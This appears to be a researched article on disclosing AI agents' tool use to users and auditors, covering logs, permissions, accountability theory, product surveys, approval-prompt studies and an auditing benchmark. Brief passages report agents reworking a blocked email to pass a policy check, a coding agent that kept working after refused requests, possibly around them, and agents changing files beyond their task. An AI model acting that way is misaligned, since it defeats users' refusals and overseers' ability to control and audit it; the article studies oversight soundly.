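# What users and auditors need to know about the tools an AI agent has used

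## What happens when an AI agent uses a tool?

An AI agent is an AI model and the software that runs it, which together pursue a task by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query, or a program that sends email or makes payments. A chatbot without tools produces text that a person then decides how to use, whereas an agent with tools can change files, spend money and write to strangers, and its user may see few of the individual steps. Disclosure of tool use means letting people find out which tools an agent could reach, what it had permission to do with them, and what it did. Users, who give the agent its tasks, want some of this information, and auditors want more because they have to judge the run later from whatever evidence survives.

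*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request that passes through a model and makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. Looking up a customer's address and changing it both count, though the consequences differ. The paper cites a study of public code repositories that found 177,436 agent tools dating from November 2024 to February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

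### One email, from request to delivery

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the sequence with an example whose records were constructed for teaching, without running an agent. A firm has a document agent that is allowed to read one matter folder (the papers of a single piece of legal work), summarise it and email documents. The firm also runs an authorization server, which issues permissions, and a mail gateway, which handles every external email. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve any external email with an attachment before it goes out, and the approval must name the recipient and the file. On 4 March 2026, the agent sends one such email on behalf of a user with the account name "alvarez".

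The run begins with a request in ordinary language, perhaps to summarise the folder and send a document to someone outside the firm. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as code that calls tools for the model and records what happened during the run. The harness passes the request to the model along with the tool list, the declared set of tools the agent may call. Each item on the list has a name, a description and a specification of the tool's arguments, which for an email tool would include a recipient and an attachment.

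The model can then reply with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is one request to use a tool and contains the tool's name and arguments. The call is only structured output. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the name and arguments, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, says the result should include the identifier of the call that produced it, because one reply can contain several calls. The model reads the result and produces either another call or a final answer. The document agent would repeat this loop several times, first with calls that return the contents of files and then with a call to "send_email".

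When the harness executes that last call, the email passes through the gateway and reaches somebody's inbox, which is the outside effect. The tool also returns an answer to the model. The developer decides what that answer contains, and it might be a detailed receipt or an error code. The user typically sees neither the delivery nor the answer, only the model's closing message. The sample in OpenAI's guide ends with the words "I've sent that email to Bob", which paraphrase the tool's answer. They omit the address and the attachment, and would read the same if the wrong Bob had received the email.

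Different organisations may run the code that executes a call, depending on the tool. The firm in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work; the company that supplies the system is the provider. Whoever built the application runs most of the tools. But Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and a single request may set off several searches before any response comes back. The response then lists what ran and what it returned. The deployer therefore has the provider's account of those calls rather than the first-hand evidence, which the provider holds.

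### Reading a log entry

A log consists of the entries that one system writes about events as they happen. The document agent's log has an entry for the email of 4 March, which looks like this in simplified form:

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | A label for this one action, which other systems can put beside their own entries |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | The software that acted |
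| Subject | user "alvarez" | The account on whose behalf it acted |
| Tool | send_email | The tool that the model called |
| Recipient (argument) | an external address | Where the email was to go |
| Attachment hash (argument) | 9f2c… | A fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file changes |
| Grant | g-5531 | The permission that the agent relied on |
| Issuer | the firm's authorization server | The system that issued the permission |
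| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | When the agent logged the action |

Without the two arguments, the entry would show only that the agent sent an email, not where it went or what was in it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened. Even the fuller entry above has no field for the user's original request, the text of the email or the tool's response.

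A grant is a permission for stated actions, issued and recorded by a system other than the agent. The agent's entry contains only the grant's number, and an agent could log a number that matches nothing. The grant is in the authorization server's log, where an entry at 10:02:11 shows that the account "alvarez" approved it for this recipient and this file. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with a hash it computed itself. The agent, the authorization server and the gateway made entries about the same email within four seconds, and those entries agree.

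A run's record is all the evidence about it: the logs, permissions, approvals and configuration. A log is only part of the record, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The agent's log is one party's account. In this example, the record also includes the gateway's log, which Zhao and colleagues treat as independent because neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls the gateway. They use the gateway's log in an audit of the firm's emails for all of March.

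### Access, permissions and history

A firm that promises to disclose its agent's tool use could be offering any of three things: tool access, permissions or action history.

An agent's tool access is the set of tools on its tool list. The document agent's list includes "send_email" with no limit on the recipient's domain, so the agent can email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The list is not evidence that the agent ever emailed anyone else. A tool list also needs a date. OpenAI offers a feature that lets a model search for more tools and load them during a run, so a list from the start of the run may be out of date by the end.

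An agent's permissions are narrower than its access. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows it. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular action. The document agent has access to every address, but grant g-5531 covers only the recipient and file that Alvarez approved. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window is not a grant, because the agent's own software records it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, applies the same idea to agents in general. A user has to delegate authority to an agent that acts for them, and audit trails should show that the agent acted for that user.

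An action history records which calls the agent made, in what order, and with what arguments and results. A history that contains only successful actions can mislead. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent had to rework the message to get it past the check.

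The evidence for these things becomes available at different times. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests when an auditor could catch an agent's failure, distinguishes the declared configuration before a run, the growing trace during it and the finished trace afterwards. Before the run, auditors can use the tool list and standing settings, such as a rule that some actions need approval, to assess what could happen. During the run, a person or an automatic check can still stop a call before it takes effect. After the run, auditors have the fullest history they will get and can combine evidence from several systems but, as Nian and colleagues point out, they cannot recreate evidence that no system captured.

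Permissions can span more than one of these periods. The firm configured its approval step long before the email of 4 March, but Alvarez approved the grant three seconds before the agent logged the action. Disclosing only the firm's approval settings would therefore omit Alvarez's approval, which is the one that matters.

### Connections to tools and to other agents

Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* introduced it in November 2024 so that developers would no longer have to maintain a separate connector for each data source. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server. The agent's software sends that server a "tools/list" request to get a list of the available tools, and a "tools/call" request, with a tool's name and arguments, to use one. The protocol is now widely used. When its current version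 was released on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits.

The two MCP requests correspond to the difference between access and history. The reply to "tools/list" lists the tools the agent can access. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows this list to vary with the requester's permissions, so two users of the same agent may have different lists. Each "tools/call" belongs in the history, including calls that fail. If a tool rejects a date in the wrong format, for instance, the server returns an error that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again, so a run that ends in one booking may contain several attempts.

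An agent can also delegate work to another agent. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and that other agents read the card and send that agent tasks without a person arranging the handover. The second agent may have its own tools, credentials and log, and it may belong to another company.

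Delegation makes it harder to work out who was responsible. A request can pass from the user through an agent, a skill (a packaged set of instructions or code that the agent loads), a tool and an outside service before it takes effect. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third party's skill that calls a service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the skill was chosen during the task. An auditor with this log would investigate B and might never learn of A.

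### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people use loosely. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

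Auditing the firm's system would mean comparing entry tx-19 with the logs of the authorization server and the gateway. The system is auditable, at least for this email, if all three logs still exist and are usable, and the auditor can obtain them. There is accountability if the comparison can lead to a finding about the email and who is responsible for it.

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, since they define auditability as whatever makes accountability possible, but the claim has more substance as a point about priorities. Much work on AI safety tries to make harmful actions less likely, through training, testing before release and checks that block bad calls. None of that helps the recipient of a misdirected email find out what happened, and an agent that has never misbehaved may still leave too little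 evidence for anyone to confirm it. Good records also don't make an agent safe, since a firm could keep excellent records of an agent that sends confidential files to the wrong people every week.

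## Why disclose an agent's tool use, and to whom?

The simplest argument for disclosure comes from the economics of delegation. An employer or client usually knows less about a piece of work than the person doing it, and economists call the resulting difficulties a principal-agent problem. In this older usage, the principal is the party that delegates and the agent is the party that acts for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the theory to AI agents. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back or ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

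Users lack information both before and after they delegate work to an agent. Beforehand, they have little idea what the agent can do, especially in a setting where nobody has tried it. Afterwards, they may be unable to tell whether it did the work properly, because close supervision is expensive and performance measures can mislead. For instance, it is much easier to measure profit than to detect the dubious practices that may have produced it. Both problems tend to grow as the work becomes more complex and the agent gets more discretion.

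Employers deal with this by rewarding good work, supervising it and punishing bad work. Kolt doubts that these methods would work on AI agents. Financial rewards might not change how an agent pursues a goal, supervision might fail when agents act at great speed and scale, and it is unclear how anyone would fine or shame software. Kolt therefore argues for more visibility into how agents operate, so that people can predict harms and hold the right parties accountable, and for rules that divide liability among agents' designers, operators and users.

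This argument is incomplete, because more information will not by itself enable people to supervise agents that act too fast for them. Disclosure helps only if someone can still use the information later, or if software monitors the agent. The legal analogy is also limited. The *Restatement of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in law, and Kolt uses agency law only to analyse the problem. The theory explains why a user is exposed, but any duty to give the user an account of the agent's actions would have to fall on a provider or a deployer.

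A human agent's knowledge is often in that person's head, whereas an AI agent's harness handles every tool call and can log it. In the law firm's case, the user Alvarez may not know which address the document agent used, but the firm can look it up. Much of the inequality in knowledge is therefore between the user and the organisation that runs the agent, and disclosure can reduce that part with fairly little effort. Disclosure does far less to explain why the model chose the call.

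### Visibility beyond the user

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for visibility on behalf of society at large. By visibility they mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They warn that when people are removed from the loop, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Testing before release cannot reveal all the consequences, because users and deployers later connect agents to new tools, and two agents built on the same system may have different tools. Regulators therefore need information about agents in use to know whether their rules still work.

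Some of the harms that concern Chan and colleagues would be invisible to any single user. They imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes hiring decisions over a long period. A bias in its choices might become apparent only when someone compares many companies. A complete history of one run would not expose such a bias.

One of the three kinds of measure they examine is an agent identifier, which tells the other party in an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. On a request to a tool, the identifier could be as simple as a header, a line of data that travels with the request. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. This card is more detailed than the A2A card of the same name. If people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier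 to the card and ask whoever runs the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, and software would probably do most of the checking. Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool or a cap on usage. A monitor could also pause a large purchase until the user confirms it, much as banks freeze accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep a log, which appeals to businesses with confidential data, but without a log an investigator has little to examine afterwards.

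Activity logs fill that gap by preserving chosen inputs and outputs. The organisation running the agent and the company providing the tool can each keep a log. The organisation's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's may show more about the effects of the tool itself. Chan and colleagues think some logs would have to outlast the agent, because harm can surface long after it has stopped running. Investigators might also have to combine the logs of two agents if one took over the other's work.

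The case for disclosure is weakest for malicious use. People can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, where no outside organisation logs its actions, and an agent can avoid a tool's official interface by using a website as a person would. Tool providers could refuse requests that lack a trusted identifier, but that might force users towards a few certified suppliers, and Chan and colleagues worry about the power those companies would gain. They suggest exploring voluntary standards, say the feasibility of the measures needs more research, and do not call for adopting any of them immediately. Voluntary disclosure would mostly cover organisations with little to hide, so it is better suited to finding errors and slow-moving harms than to catching criminals.

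### Answering to someone who can act

Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability ends with an auditor's findings. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives an older and stricter definition from the study of government. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor must answer, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

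Those consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but are still effective at getting complaints put right. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, there is only "non-committal provision of information". On this view, a company that publishes its agents' logs is transparent, which may help a forum do its work, but publishing them does not by itself make the company accountable.

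An AI agent cannot pay a fine or lose a career, so the actor has to be a person or an organisation, such as the law firm. The firm's record must be good enough for the firm to explain what happened and for someone else to challenge the explanation. This fills part of the gap in the argument from delegation, because a forum works after the event, when the agent's speed matters less. Bovens also points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies in advance, so a firm that expects an audit has a reason to tighten its agent's permissions.

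The forum first has to find the right actor. This is hard for outsiders because so many people contribute to what an organisation does, a difficulty known as the problem of "many hands". In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified it as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists Nissenbaum among writers who wanted to look beyond liability, the question of who must pay, to answerability.

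Records of tool use help with some of these barriers more than others. They can help distinguish the roles of the user who gave the instruction, the agent that filled in the address and the service that delivered the message. They also make it harder to blame the AI when a grant shows that a person approved that exact recipient, or to blame a bug when the same error has been in the logs for months. But a software owner is liable only under a law or a contract, whatever the logs show.

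How much detail a forum needs depends on whom it means to hold responsible. Bovens describes four strategies. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, any member of it, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Bovens considers the individual strategy morally far better than blaming leaders or whole groups, but it requires the fullest evidence. To hold the law firm responsible for an email, a court might need little more than proof that the firm's agent sent it. The court would need the whole record to divide responsibility among the administrator who set the agent's permissions, the developer who wrote the email tool, and Alvarez.

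### What each party has to decide

Organisations usually answer to several forums at once, which want different information and judge by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes". It would arise even in a small incident, for example if the document agent's email of 4 March had gone to the wrong lawyer with a client's confidential file attached.

| Party | What it has to decide | What it needs to know | When |
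|---|---|---|---|
| User (Alvarez) | Whether to approve the email, and later whether to try to undo the mistake | The address and the file; afterwards, what the gateway delivered and to whom | Just before sending, and soon after |
| Deployer (the firm) | Whether to suspend the agent or narrow its access, and whom to notify | Every call in the run, including blocked and failed ones; the agent's version and settings; similar errors in other runs | Within hours |
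| Auditor | Whether the firm followed its approval policy in March, and who was responsible if it did not | The policy, the grants, the logs of the agent, authorization server and gateway, and evidence that no emails are missing from them | Weeks or months later |
| Regulator | Whether the firm broke the law, and whether other firms have the same problem | Identifiable records of this incident; summary figures for many firms | After a complaint, and at intervals |
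| Person affected (the client) | Whether to complain, demand a remedy or claim compensation | That an agent sent the file, who received it, and which organisation is answerable | As soon as the firm finds out |

The argument from delegation applies mainly to the user and the deployer. The client never instructed the agent and may not know it exists, so the client's claim to information rests on having suffered the harm. This claim is the easiest to overlook because the client has no account on the system where a notice could appear. An identifier in the email would have shown the recipient that an agent was involved, but it would not have informed the client.

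A single disclosure could not serve all five parties. Alvarez has to check two facts before approving the email and would struggle to find them among the entries an auditor needs, while a short confirmation for Alvarez would be useless to the auditor. Chan and colleagues propose varying how many records each party can see, and in how much detail, so that each gets only the minimum its legitimate purpose requires. One reason is that information about an agent can also be information about its user.

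### Seeing is not knowing

Many scholars dispute the assumption that disclosure leads to accountability. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They object mainly that people can see inside a system without being able to understand it, let alone govern it. They cite Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the problem arose.

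This objection rules out any claim that a log of tool calls explains an agent, but it is much weaker against the claim that a log can establish what the agent did. An auditor can find out that an email went to the wrong address without understanding the model. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and software that interact in it, rather than inside one component. An auditor does this on a small scale by comparing the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the gateway.

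Other items on their list are harder to answer. Disclosure may change nothing if the organisation is powerful enough to withstand bad publicity. It can burden individuals with finding and interpreting information that they have no time or training to use. It can also hide important information if an organisation releases, deliberately or not, so much material that nobody finds it. A busy agent could easily produce that much. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, similarly conclude that an organisation can share all its documents and code for an algorithm without achieving transparency if the relevant audience cannot understand them, and that there is no accountability without a critical audience. These are strong reasons not to rely on giving users the full log, but weaker reasons not to give it to an auditor who has the time, the skill and someone to report to.

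Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) object in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. They say much the same about full transparency as a means to accountability. Code is hard to interpret, even for experts. In machine learning, the decision rule comes from data and is not written in the code. If a system keeps changing, its rule may be different by the time anyone studies the published version. Even a person who understands the rule may not know whether the organisation applied it in her case.

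That last doubt is a reason to keep action records, because such records concern the particular case. Kroll and colleagues themselves urge designers to build systems that leave evidence for later review. They also note that a process that depends on its surroundings, such as a fast-changing database, may behave differently when someone runs it again. Many agents depend on their surroundings in this way, so an investigator who repeats Alvarez's request a month later may get a different email. The evidence therefore has to come from the original run.

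The "not necessary" half of their argument limits how much an organisation must disclose. One technique they recommend is the cryptographic commitment, roughly a digital sealed envelope, which lets an organisation prove later that it had fixed a rule by a certain date without publishing the rule at the time. The law firm could use one to show an auditor that its approval policy was in place before 4 March. Accountability therefore requires that someone can check the evidence, but not that everyone can see it.

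Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that complying with a rule does not make the rule a good one. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to them, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Tool records have the same limitation. A hiring agent might keep to its permissions in every call and still reject one group of applicants unfairly. To detect this, someone would have to compare outcomes across many applicants and be willing to call the policy itself unfair.

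Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops a different worry, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that transparency to the public leads people to hide their real reasons and invent more presentable ones. The worry applies most to explanations. The address on an email leaves little room for invention, but a manager who expects strangers to read the note justifying the email's approval may give a more presentable reason than the real one.

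### Which arguments hold up

The narrowest argument for disclosure withstands these criticisms best. When an agent's action has harmed someone, a forum with the power to act needs to know what the agent did, under whose authority and through which systems. Nobody can reliably recover those facts by inspecting the model or repeating the run. This argument holds even if the public never reads the logs and the logs don't explain the model's behaviour, but it depends on the record being trustworthy.

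The argument for telling users still holds, but more narrowly. A short notice of an important action is useful to users if it arrives while they can still refuse or correct the action. A complete history of tool use is useful mainly to users who have the skill to question it or can pass it to someone who does.

The case for society-wide visibility is plausible but weaker. It requires many organisations to keep comparable records and someone to analyse them together, and it will miss organisations that avoid keeping records. There is little support for the claims that disclosure prevents harm by itself or that it makes people trust a system. Chan and colleagues reject the first because people harmed by agents may know exactly what happened and still lack the power to intervene. Ananny and Crawford found little good empirical work to confirm the second, and a record that exposes a serious mistake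 may rightly reduce trust.

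## What do agent products show their users today?

As of 31 December 2025, ten of 30 leading AI agents gave their users detailed traces of what the agent did, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

Staufer and colleagues chose 30 products from 95 candidates. Each can act with little supervision, can be used without programming, and has either a large following or a major company behind it. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, demonstrations and, where possible, their own accounts, but they ran no experiments. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

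Besides the ten agents with detailed traces, six summarized the model's reasoning but gave no detailed trace of its tool calls. Alvarez might read in a summary that the agent is about to contact outside counsel, but not see the address. The summary may also be wrong. For many of the business platforms, it was unclear from public information whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. That number comes from a separate field about activity statistics, so the three figures do not divide the 30 agents into separate groups. The same agent could show every action and still keep no statistics.

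A trace helps users intervene only if they can also stop the agent. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented stop control, while four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Coding agents generally asked permission before editing files or running commands, whereas some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments. Perplexity's Comet browser gave users little chance to steer a task once it had begun.

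People outside the conversation could see even less. For 21 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

These findings describe what companies documented, which may be less than what their products do. "None found" in the Index means the researchers found no public information; they used a different label for a confirmed absence. The Index also leaves out specialised products, including legal ones, so it provides little information about tools like the law firm's document agent.

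### Fuller histories, mostly for administrators

Since the Index's cutoff, Anthropic has documented much more detailed histories for organisations that use its agents, including Claude Cowork, which works with a user's files and connected services. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can send a stream of events to their own monitoring systems. The events cover each tool call, whether it succeeded and how long it took. They also show whether the user approved an action or it went ahead automatically under existing permissions. A shared identifier links all the events that followed from one prompt.

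No events are sent until an administrator sets a destination, and by default they leave out prompt text, the agent's responses and tool inputs. With these defaults, a firm could see that a call had succeeded but not where an email went. Administrators can turn on the missing content for many sessions, but not for those that users start on the web or in the mobile app. Including this content calls for caution because tool inputs can contain sensitive information.

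Anthropic announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that Enterprise customers could also retrieve transcripts of sessions with both agents, including prompts, responses and the content of tool calls. Each transcript includes a verified user identity and timestamps. Anthropic said this closed a gap, because compliance teams could already retrieve ordinary Claude chats this way. The feature launched in beta and did not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through several other companies' cloud services.

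According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a user's chats and the agent's browsing history and screenshots stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. This suits a user who wants to check a booking, but a person under investigation could delete the evidence before an auditor sees it. An organisation that exports Cowork events to its own system can set its own retention period.

OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a dashboard where developers who build agents on its platform can search for a session and inspect its tool calls and subagents, the helpers that the main agent gives work to. The people who use those agents see whatever the developer chooses to show them. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write data require a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can change that setting.

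A logging feature can also fail unnoticed. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large service into smaller ones and set a variable incorrectly, so its developer platform dropped some audit log events. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of events. OpenAI opened an incident in February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

### Do people read approval prompts?

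An approval prompt is in principle the most useful disclosure a user can get, because it comes before the action. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do not accept everything. They may reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, or because it is easier to understand.

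Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that the study was about approvals. They may also have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment would not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Still, 13.6% is so far from reliable review that these caveats can't easily explain the gap.

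Independent surveys are consistent with this, though they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't always make up for this, because an action can leave no trace in the finished code. A developer might check every line and never notice that the agent had read a password file.

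Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, against 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey cannot show what caused the association.

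Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to uncritically approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Many prompts don't include such concrete details. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files; some involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Alvarez had an easier decision because a person without technical training can check an email's recipient and attachment.

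The industry has responded by asking people for approval less often. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Software called a classifier labels each tool call as safe or risky and blocks those it labels risky. It stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

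If the classifier is as good as these results suggest, users are safer with it than with prompts they barely read. They will also see fewer actions as they happen, so the history they can read afterwards matters more. That history needs to show whether a person or a classifier approved each action, not just that it was approved.

### Who looks at the history afterwards?

There is less evidence about whether users read histories than about prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Two-thirds of respondents said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps when reviewing its work. But 42.1% of those who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning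 because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, by contrast, only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The two figures are compatible, since glancing at steps on a screen takes much less effort than keeping and auditing a log. Neither study observed how often people opened a history after a run. Both recruited volunteers who work with software, and people in other jobs may find these histories harder to read.

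Salerno and colleagues found reasons to doubt people's confidence that they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. Some interviewees could follow the output but not how the agent used their data or decided when to ask permission. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read the agent's requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and the same share said they had become less careful over time.

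People still wanted better records. Asked what they would change, 57.9% chose persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee wanted a log of every command. Another imagined a map of the computer's files showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". People who want a log may not read it routinely, but it can still be valuable when something has gone wrong.

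The interviewees had seen things go wrong. One was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that required permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A history of both the refused calls and the later successful ones would have helped the interviewee find out.

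Two other surprises would be harder to find in a log. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document. Both agents acted within their permissions, so an auditor would need the users' original requests to see that the agents had done too much.

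More detail alone would not solve the problem, because these users already skip some of what they can see. Salerno and colleagues recommend drawing attention to important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used. A product could do this in a short summary and keep the complete history for anyone who needs it. But the software would have to identify which actions were unexpected, and it may have no more information than the auditor about what the user intended.

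### What can a tool list reveal?

The agent that changed too many projects had more access than its task required, which someone could in principle have spotted before the run by comparing the two. A tool list would be a convenient way to identify excessive access, if it were enough, because it is easy to publish and contains no private details of any run.

Zhao and colleagues test this idea in CatchBench, the benchmark that compares what auditors can find before, during and after a run. They collected 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each configuration pairs a task or role with a list of capabilities, such as tools, and a method has to flag the capabilities the task does not need.

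The benchmark measures success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of unnecessary capabilities that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent has ten tools and needs six of them. Flagging all ten as unnecessary finds all four unnecessary tools, so recall is 1, but precision is only 0.4 and the F1 score is 0.57. A method that flags five tools, three of them correctly, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.67. Flagging everything is useless as advice but scores not much lower, so a method's F1 score is hard to interpret without the score for flagging everything.

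Across all the configurations, flagging every capability as unnecessary scored 0.601. A scanner that combines five simple rules, based on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, scored 0.654. The scanner found 91% of the unnecessary capabilities, and its score implies that about half of its flags were correct, compared with about 43% for flagging everything. On the 1,182 configurations that both the scanner and a language model checked, the language model did somewhat better, scoring 0.695 against 0.648.

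Even this modest advantage is hard to interpret, because the pooled score mixes very different data. Zhao and co-authors reran the test for *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and listed the results by source:

| Source of configurations | Basis for calling a capability unnecessary | Flagging everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | Language models' judgement | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflow templates | Language models' judgement | 0.154 | 0.411 |
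| MCP servers | Language models' judgement | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | The benchmark's split between user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | The agent did not use it in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers added it deliberately | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | A mixture | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The scanner's best result, on InjecAgent, is also the least informative, because every InjecAgent list puts the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that ignores the tools' names and flags everything except the first item scores a perfect 1.000. A high score on this source could therefore reflect the order of the list rather than a method's ability to recognise excessive access.

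Other sources also have problems. A few MCP servers with very long tool lists strongly influence the pooled score. The SWE-agent labels mark a tool as unnecessary if the agent did not use it in one run, even though it might need the tool in another. In the synthetic configurations, the researchers added the excess tools themselves.

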